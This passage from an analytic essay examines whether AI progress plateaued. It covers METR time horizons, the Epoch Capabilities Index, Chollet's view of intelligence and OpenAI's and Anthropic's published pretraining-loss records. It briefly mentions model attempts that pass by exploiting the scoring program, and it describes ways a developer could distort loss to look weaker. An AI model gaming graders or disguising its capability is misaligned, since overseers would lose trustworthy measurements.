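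A strong common factor does not prove general ability either. Later models tend to be better at everything because companies work on everything at once. A company that trained separately for mathematics, code and science would raise all three scores together, even if practice in one subject didn't help with the others. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the common factor's share on five benchmarks fell from 90% to a still high 77%, so newer models' advantage over older ones explains only part of the pattern. The rest could come from a shared ability, or from some companies having more data and compute for every kind of training.

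### Learning new things

Neither transfer nor correlated scores would satisfy François Chollet, whose *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separated skill from intelligence. Skill is what a system can do, and a developer can buy it with enough training data. Intelligence, for Chollet, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Measuring it requires four things: the scope of tasks, the system's priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience (the practice it has had) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the test differs from what it has practised). In a simplified form, a system that reaches a given level of skill on a task earns

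intelligence ∝ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the overall measure is an average over many tasks. More practice can raise the skill and lower the intelligence implied by it.

Ilya Sutskever illustrated the claim by comparing two students in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said language models are like the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

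He thought models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described asking a model to fix a bug and having it introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspected that companies designed much of their reinforcement learning with popular tests in mind, which would explain why models did so well on those tests but had so little economic effect.

Sutskever concluded that people probably have a better way of learning than models do, though he allowed that neurons might simply do more computing than researchers think. He accepted that evolution prepared people to learn vision and movement quickly, much as pretraining prepares a model. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have shaped.

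Karpathy had made a related complaint a month earlier. In *AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that models were bad at "code that has never been written before". He had just written nanochat, a complete system for building a chatbot, in about 8,000 lines. He had replaced a standard component for coordinating eight processors with his own routine, and the coding models kept trying to put the standard one back. He blamed this on too much reliance on remembered text, and wanted researchers to strip out much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. He also thought reinforcement learning was crude because it rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the mistaken ones. Yet he found GPT-5 Pro surprisingly good compared with what had existed a year earlier.

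Both men were comparing models with people. Models could learn more efficiently every year and still learn far less efficiently than people, so these arguments are stronger evidence of a gap between models and people than of a plateau. Sutskever made this distinction himself after headlines reported that he had declared the end of scaling. He wrote on X that current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (reported by The Decoder, 2025).

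To find out whether new models learn better than old ones, researchers need tasks that none of them has seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small interactive environments and compares the number of moves a model needs to solve each one on first contact with the number a person needs. Models' scores rose steeply during 2026. On the earlier ARC puzzles, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found more than thousandfold differences in efficiency between systems with similar accuracy.

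*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such tests may measure a talent for one type of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Counting moves accounts only for the practice a model gets during the test, while Chollet's definition also includes everything that came before. A model trained on thousands of similar games would need few moves in a new one, just as the student with 10,000 hours of practice would do well in a new programming contest.

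## Early to mid-2026: longer tasks, combined scores and tests that ran out of hard questions

Researchers had few ways to measure how fast a model learns, so people debating a plateau in 2026 relied mostly on measures of what models could already do. They repeatedly cited two, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How METR measures a task

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

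METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as quickly as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where METR had no reliable timings, it mostly used an expert's estimate. The professionals had never seen the projects, so a two-hour task is roughly two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and someone who already knew the code would probably need less.

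A model attempts each task six times, and METR looks for attempts that passed only by exploiting the scoring program. It then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h and k are fitted parameters. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which p is 0.8, is a quarter of h if k is 1 and a sixteenth of h if k is 0.5.

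The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not the model's working time, and the model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Many small jobs don't add up to a long task. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

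A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Faster doubling

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the calculation with 228 tasks, 31 of them estimated to take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version.

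| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure barely changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. The recent figures did change, even though the models were the same. With the new tasks, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR attributed most of this to the mix of tasks and to chance, so a difference of 20 or 30 days between two published doubling times means little. On both sets of tasks, however, growth was faster after 2024 than over the whole period.

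Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was well above the earlier trend. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. In March METR corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. On 14 January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after joining METR, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but warned readers not to take the 12-hour estimate literally.

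### Running out of long tasks

METR can only locate a model's horizon if the model fails some of the longer tasks. This was already a problem in late 2025, when METR's announcement for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gave an interval reaching up to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not believe the model was that good, but it had too few long tasks to rule it out. When it added more long tasks in January 2026, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

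Opus 4.6 undid that improvement within weeks. It solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter described the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated".

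In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the latest entry in METR's update log on 6 October was still the one from 8 May. So the line on METR's chart still stopped at about 16 hours that autumn, while companies were releasing better models every few months.

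On 20 November, METR published new measurements based on its tests of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tasks include some that are much longer and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays figures from The Information that put the time horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, or about 40 hours, and doubling every 3.6 months. Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours by the end of the year.

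Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found a similar division inside AI companies. When progress was easy to check, as it is when optimising a program or looking for security holes, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at jobs that required strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent.

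So the longer horizons are strong evidence that models are getting better at software tasks, and much weaker evidence of general ability. METR has found that horizons have grown exponentially in other fields too, but it expects their lengths to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

### Is half the time good enough?

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus criticized METR's first chart. He has argued that succeeding half the time is a low bar.

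METR's own curve seems to make the objection devastating. In the fit that gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, or 870 minutes, the 80% horizon was about 63 minutes. Putting both numbers into the formula gives k = 0.53, and the other points on the curve follow from that:

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 63 minutes |
| 95% | about 3 minutes |
| 99% | about 9 seconds |

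If the last two rows were right, Opus 4.6 could not be trusted with anything longer than making a cup of tea.

The 80% figure is reasonably well supported because METR has many tasks of around an hour. The 95% and 99% figures come almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. A logistic curve uses the same k everywhere, so a few failures on very short tasks flatten the whole curve and greatly lower the 95% point. Those failures may come from an unclear instruction or a broken scoring program. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon for this reason. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty ones could change the result.

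The assumption that tasks get steadily harder for models as they get longer for people is also wrong for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on 3-minute tasks should therefore do nearly as well on 30-minute ones, and a small change in the data could move its 95% horizon from 3 minutes to 30.

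People are not perfectly reliable on these tasks either. METR leaves failed attempts out of its human timings, so a 12-hour task is one that took successful contractors about 12 hours, and others may have given up. A model that always fails on the same third of tasks is also easier to work with than one that fails on a random third, since users can learn which tasks not to give it.

Even so, Marcus is right that the headline number is a poor measure of how much work anyone can hand over unchecked. For Opus 4.6, an hour is a much better estimate than 14.5 hours, and even an hour is probably too high. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, and it found that agents did substantially worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with data that OpenAI and Google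 had published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates were extrapolated from ECI scores because METR's old suite could not measure these models, so extrapolation error may account for part of the gap.

None of this shows that models have stopped improving. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. Naam's more relevant finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart. If that continues, models are still becoming more useful, but more slowly than benchmarks indicate.

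### How the ECI works

A single test covers only a limited range of ability. The ECI gets around this by joining many tests together, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D scores 50% on it. The number a measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI has scores for about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks, with many gaps, and uses a computer to find the values of C, D and a that best fit them all. If enough models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new test is. The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them so that Claude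 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The formula also shows how a saturated test can make steady progress look like a plateau. In a made-up example, five models, each ten points more capable than the last, take two tests with difficulties of 120 and 160, both with a = 0.1.

| Capability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 27% |
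| 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.3% | 73% |
| 180 | 99.8% | 88% |

The models in the table improve by the same amount each time, but on the easier test the gains shrink from 7 percentage points to 3, then 1, then half a point. Someone who followed only that test would conclude that progress had plateaued around the third model. On the harder test, the second gain is bigger than the first, which looks like an acceleration. Real tests can be even more misleading, because some of their official answers are wrong. If 3% of those answers are wrong, the last three models will all score around 96% and look equally good.

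Test makers have responded with harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and the later versions of ARC-AGI. A combined index can add these as they are released, so it saturates less easily than any single test, but its results depend on which new tests people choose to write.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date.

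A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the first three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration.

One reading is that reasoning models did speed up progress, but WeirdML V2 was poorly suited to detecting it. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers had not been training them for that setting. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

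Much of the acceleration may instead have come from the tests. Around 2024, researchers published many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and reasoning, which are what reasoning models are good at. The newer benchmarks also tend to separate models more sharply. The ECI's formula allows for this, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, which is unlikely. METR's suite similarly joins very short tasks to longer ones. A longer task needs many correct steps in a row, so a small gain in accuracy per step can produce a large jump in success, as in the earlier bookkeeping example. Models were moving from the short tasks to the long ones at about the time the trend steepened. If both measures have the same flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence that progress sped up.

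Later results suggest that the acceleration was real, at least in software. In Time Horizon 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, already well past the very short tasks. Opus 4.6, released just under a year later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which means the horizon doubled roughly every hundred days. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was about 145 days, still well below the long-run 196. The case is much weaker for general ability, because progress did not speed up on the one measure that developers had not been aiming at. It did not slow down there either, and none of the four measures supports the idea that progress was levelling off.

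### Anthropic's models

METR looked for a more recent change of pace at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work there, with about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

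The result depends a good deal on how METR calculated it. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for why including them lowered the figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone may be the better guide. METR settled on about twice the earlier rate for well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

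METR also guessed that AI's help with research was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR cited no decisive evidence for this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) nevertheless relied on the guess when they moved their forecasts to earlier dates. They all now expected AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

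Outsiders cannot check this assessment, which limits how much it can support. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is much better evidence against a plateau than for a doubling of speed, since even the lowest estimate, 1.1, means that Anthropic's progress had not slowed.

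### Faster on what scale?

Calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that a point near the top of an index represents as much ability as a point lower down, but nobody has found a unit of ability that stays the same size along the whole scale. In the ECI, the S-shaped curve determines how many points separate a score of 88% from one of 95%. A somewhat different curve could fit the benchmark results about as well and place the models different distances apart.

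Time horizons have a similar problem, even though an hour is a real unit, because the size of an advance depends on whether it is counted in hours or doublings. METR's corrected estimates are about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That gain of 7.1 hours is larger than the gain from all previous work on AI combined. But it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2, which had a horizon of 2 seconds, and Opus 4.5. At the long-run rate, 1.3 doublings would take about eight months, and this step took two and a half.

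Doublings also differ in difficulty. According to Fithian's analysis, raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the logistic formula produces exponential growth almost automatically. Its author tried to estimate models' horizons from their overall accuracy alone. On METR's tasks, each doubling has come with a gain of about six percentage points in success rate, so if a series of models gains six points at regular intervals, its horizon will appear to grow exponentially.

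That is a fair warning about the shape of the curve, but the growth is real. The formula works only because longer tasks are harder for models, and METR could have found that they weren't. A model that can complete ten-hour jobs can do things that a model limited to one-hour jobs cannot, whatever scale is used to measure the difference.

The choice of scale therefore matters a great deal for claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down, and much less for claims that it has stopped, because stretching or squeezing a scale changes the distances between models but not their order. A crude scale is enough to check whether new models still beat old ones, provided the test still has questions the best models get wrong. Opus 4.6, for example, ranked above Opus 4.5. Their confidence intervals overlap, but much of that uncertainty comes from METR's selection of tasks, which was the same for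 both models.

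## 2026: faster gains in pretraining and the records the companies published

Benchmarks saturate, but a company can measure pretraining loss on the same text for years. Until late 2026 the leading companies did not publish those measurements, and people argued about pretraining from anonymous reports and guesses about model size. OpenAI published its loss measurements on 22 November 2026, in Jakub Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Anthropic published its own on 4 December. Pachocki wrote that competitors would learn from the figures where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

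### OpenAI's record

OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same held-out text from its own codebase. It had relied on such text since at least 2023, when it forecast GPT-4's loss on its own code. The machine-learning tools company Weights & Biases reported that the GPT-4.5 team also preferred such text to public benchmarks, whose questions often appear in training text.

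According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on both companies' records by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives more exact figures for some of the later models.

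Raising e to the power of minus each of these losses gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct tokens, which is roughly its typical confidence in the right answer.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
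| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The rise from 40% to 47% applies to every token, and the probabilities multiply over a passage. Astra would give a typical passage of 100 tokens a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 did (e^(91 − 76.1)), provided both models split it into the same tokens.

杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that Pachocki also matched losses to abilities. At GPT-3.5's loss, models could hold a fluent conversation. At GPT-4's, they could make good use of a written chain of reasoning, and OpenAI went on to build its reasoning models. Below a loss of 0.8, they became far more capable in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics.

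Earlier research partly supports this idea. Du (2024) tested language models on 12 datasets and found that their results depended on pretraining loss, regardless of the size of the model or the amount of training text. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all of those tasks.

But Pachocki drew up his list after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The later models had also been trained with far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4, so the list cannot show how much of their mathematical ability came from better prediction.

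### The stall and its end

For most of the period the record covers, OpenAI's loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz concluded that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the one exception. Many critics had suspected this in 2024 and 2025, and they were largely right about OpenAI.

Raschka took the same chart as proof that pretraining had never plateaued and had only been "boring" compared with reinforcement learning. The two readings are compatible. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4, so larger pretraining runs still worked, but OpenAI's next models, up to GPT-5.2, went back to a loss close to GPT-4's. Loss fell by only about 0.03 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compared with 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Raschka said he would love to see the chart with compute on the horizontal axis, which would help show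 whether the 0.03 drop was smaller than a scaling law predicts.

The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5, and later models had much lower losses. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to the record. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to Astra's would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

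The exact multiple is uncertain because there are so few models after the break. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times. METR left out of the fit the internal model, whose loss was 0.029 lower than Astra's, about two months of progress at the new rate. Even a fourfold increase refutes the inference that the stall meant OpenAI's pretraining had reached its end.

### Why the loss fell so quickly

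The simplest explanation for the jump is a delay followed by a rush. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that public information explained most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

OpenAI also had more computing capacity than it had managed to use for pretraining, which gw called a compute overhang. Once it had solved its training problems, it could apply two years of accumulated improvements and then quickly train larger and larger models. gw estimated that five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so the gap was long enough for this, especially if some runs overlapped. gw did not claim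 to have proved this explanation, but called it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticised METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, neither of METR's two rates describes OpenAI's underlying progress very well, because the fast rate includes gains from work done during the slow years. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.15, an average of 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one. The loss should also fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research and spare compute, so the next few base models will be a good test of gw's explanation.

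AI itself may have sped up the research. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 reported in *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) that OpenAI said its coding agent Codex had contributed to insights about pretraining. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

The timing makes this a poor explanation for the start of the fall. A large model ready in March would have begun training around the end of 2025, and its developers would have made the main design decisions earlier, when agents presumably still failed at most such tasks. AI help could have mattered much more for the base models trained over the summer. It could also have added to the rush that gw described, for example by helping researchers test old ideas more quickly.

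Toby Ord raised a different worry, that the curve's shape might come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely but possible, and noted that OpenAI admitted having only a small amount of held-out code. A small sample matters less here than in an opinion poll, because OpenAI tested every model on the same code. If that code was unusually easy to predict, it would have been easy for GPT-4 too.

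A change of tokenizer could distort the comparison more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o switched to one with about 200,000. If, for example, the larger vocabulary split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, each slightly harder to predict, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 did would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, GPT-4o's published loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old scale, and some of the apparent stall would have been real progress. A tokenizer change could explain a steep fall two years later only if OpenAI had switched again.

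The record is also limited because it measures how well the models predict OpenAI's own codebase. Raschka lists adjusting the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous ways to improve pretraining. A base model trained on more code should predict that codebase better, but it may be no better at predicting a medical chart or a novel. The record therefore shows that OpenAI's base models became much better at predicting code, but it is weaker evidence that they became better at predicting text in general. Newport's complaint that models were improving mainly at programming could in principle apply to pretraining too.

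### Anthropic's record

Anthropic's figures help separate these explanations because they come from a different company and different text. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Jared Kaplan's warning that the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

The table gives some of the models from Anthropic's chart, as 机器之心 lists them, with their scores on the company's capability index, the AECI.

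| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
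| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

By 机器之心's own numbers, Anthropic's loss has recently been falling about twice as fast as before, which suggests a milder change than the sharp downward turn it describes in this curve in 2026. The loss fell by 0.063 in the little over three years between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, or about 0.02 a year, and by 0.025 in the seven months between Mythos Preview and the strongest internal model, or about 0.04 a year. The change is smaller still if only released models are counted.

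Over the whole period the two companies made similar progress. OpenAI's loss fell by 26% from GPT-3.5 to its internal model, and Anthropic's fell by 28% from Claude 1 to its own internal model. The comparison is rough because the lowest possible loss differs from one text to another. But Anthropic spread its gains over most of the period, while OpenAI made more than half of its gains in 2026. This looks more like OpenAI catching up than a breakthrough that sped up pretraining everywhere, so Anthropic's record favours gw's account.

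METR found that Anthropic's capability scores grew nearly twice as fast from October 2025. nostalgebraist suspected that this was a delayed version of OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning arrived, rather than a sign that coding agents were speeding up research. If better base models had caused the change, Anthropic's pretraining loss should have started to fall faster at about the same time. Between February 2025 and April 2026 it fell by 0.025 a year, hardly more than the earlier average. This somewhat supports nostalgebraist's suspicion, but agents may still have helped researchers improve the reinforcement learning.

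### What loss leaves out

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to relying on it alone mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models are the clearest example. The losses below are OpenAI's and the capability scores are on Anthropic's index, both as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
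|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the ECI. On a benchmark with the slope used in the earlier ECI example, that gain would take a model from 50% to 90%. Lorica attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss would put the weaker model first.

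Anthropic's models also improved with little or no change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. In 2026, Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower.

Pachocki acknowledges part of this in his essay, writing that a chain of reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, although it can greatly improve its answers. Reinforcement learning may also still need a low loss to work well, since it depends on a base model that sometimes succeeds.

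The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell several times faster than before but the ECI did not accelerate equally. On 5 December, METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's Swedish article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while the ECI and another capability index, the MCI, did not.

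The history of OpenAI's models makes the idea plausible. From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose quickly because the models learned to use long chains of reasoning, a gain that loss cannot measure. If later models gained less from even longer chains, faster improvement in the base models could have made up the difference and kept the ECI rising at a fairly steady rate. No published figures yet show how large either effect was.

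Loss is also easy to distort. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model assigns a probability of zero to every token containing a Z. Minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but a company could distort loss more subtly by adopting an unusual tokenizer or training the model to predict several tokens at once.

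Kaplan adds that a developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Either change would make the loss look worse without necessarily weakening the finished product. No customer pays for a low pretraining loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. A company that wanted a lower ECI score would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results. The risk of such manipulation is greatest if companies agree to limit loss, as Pachocki proposed. OpenAI trained most of the models in its record long before his proposal, when it had no such reason to make them look weak.

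The fall in loss is also hard to judge because nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach on OpenAI's code. 杨 reports Pachocki's caveat that close to this floor, a tiny fall in loss might accompany a large gain in intelligence. If the floor is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 closed about half of the remaining distance, as much as a hundredfold increase in compute did in the Chinchilla example. If the floor is 0.3, the same fall closed only a quarter of the distance, which took less than a tenfold increase in that example. The Chinchilla figures come from different text, so they are only a rough guide.

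### Data, methods and compute

A lower loss can come from using more compute or from using the same compute more efficiently. Much of Anthropic's recent progress seems to have come from efficiency. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5's pretraining would have taken if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of growth in compute.

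Kaplan explained that better algorithms had become the main source of growth in models' capabilities. He thought a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so compute still matters, but the size of the final run is a poor guide to how good a model is.

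*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to find out where such efficiency comes from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The 2019 text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on the whole web and used a trained filter to select the text most likely to improve a model.

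Patel and Han then trained small models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or a 2025 recipe with 2019 text. They couldn't compare the models by loss, because each had been trained on a different kind of text, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions. They repeated some runs to reduce the noise.

At the largest scale tested, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were largely independent, and adding them accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Together, they therefore cut the compute needed by a factor of roughly 44, which means efficiency a little less than doubled every year.

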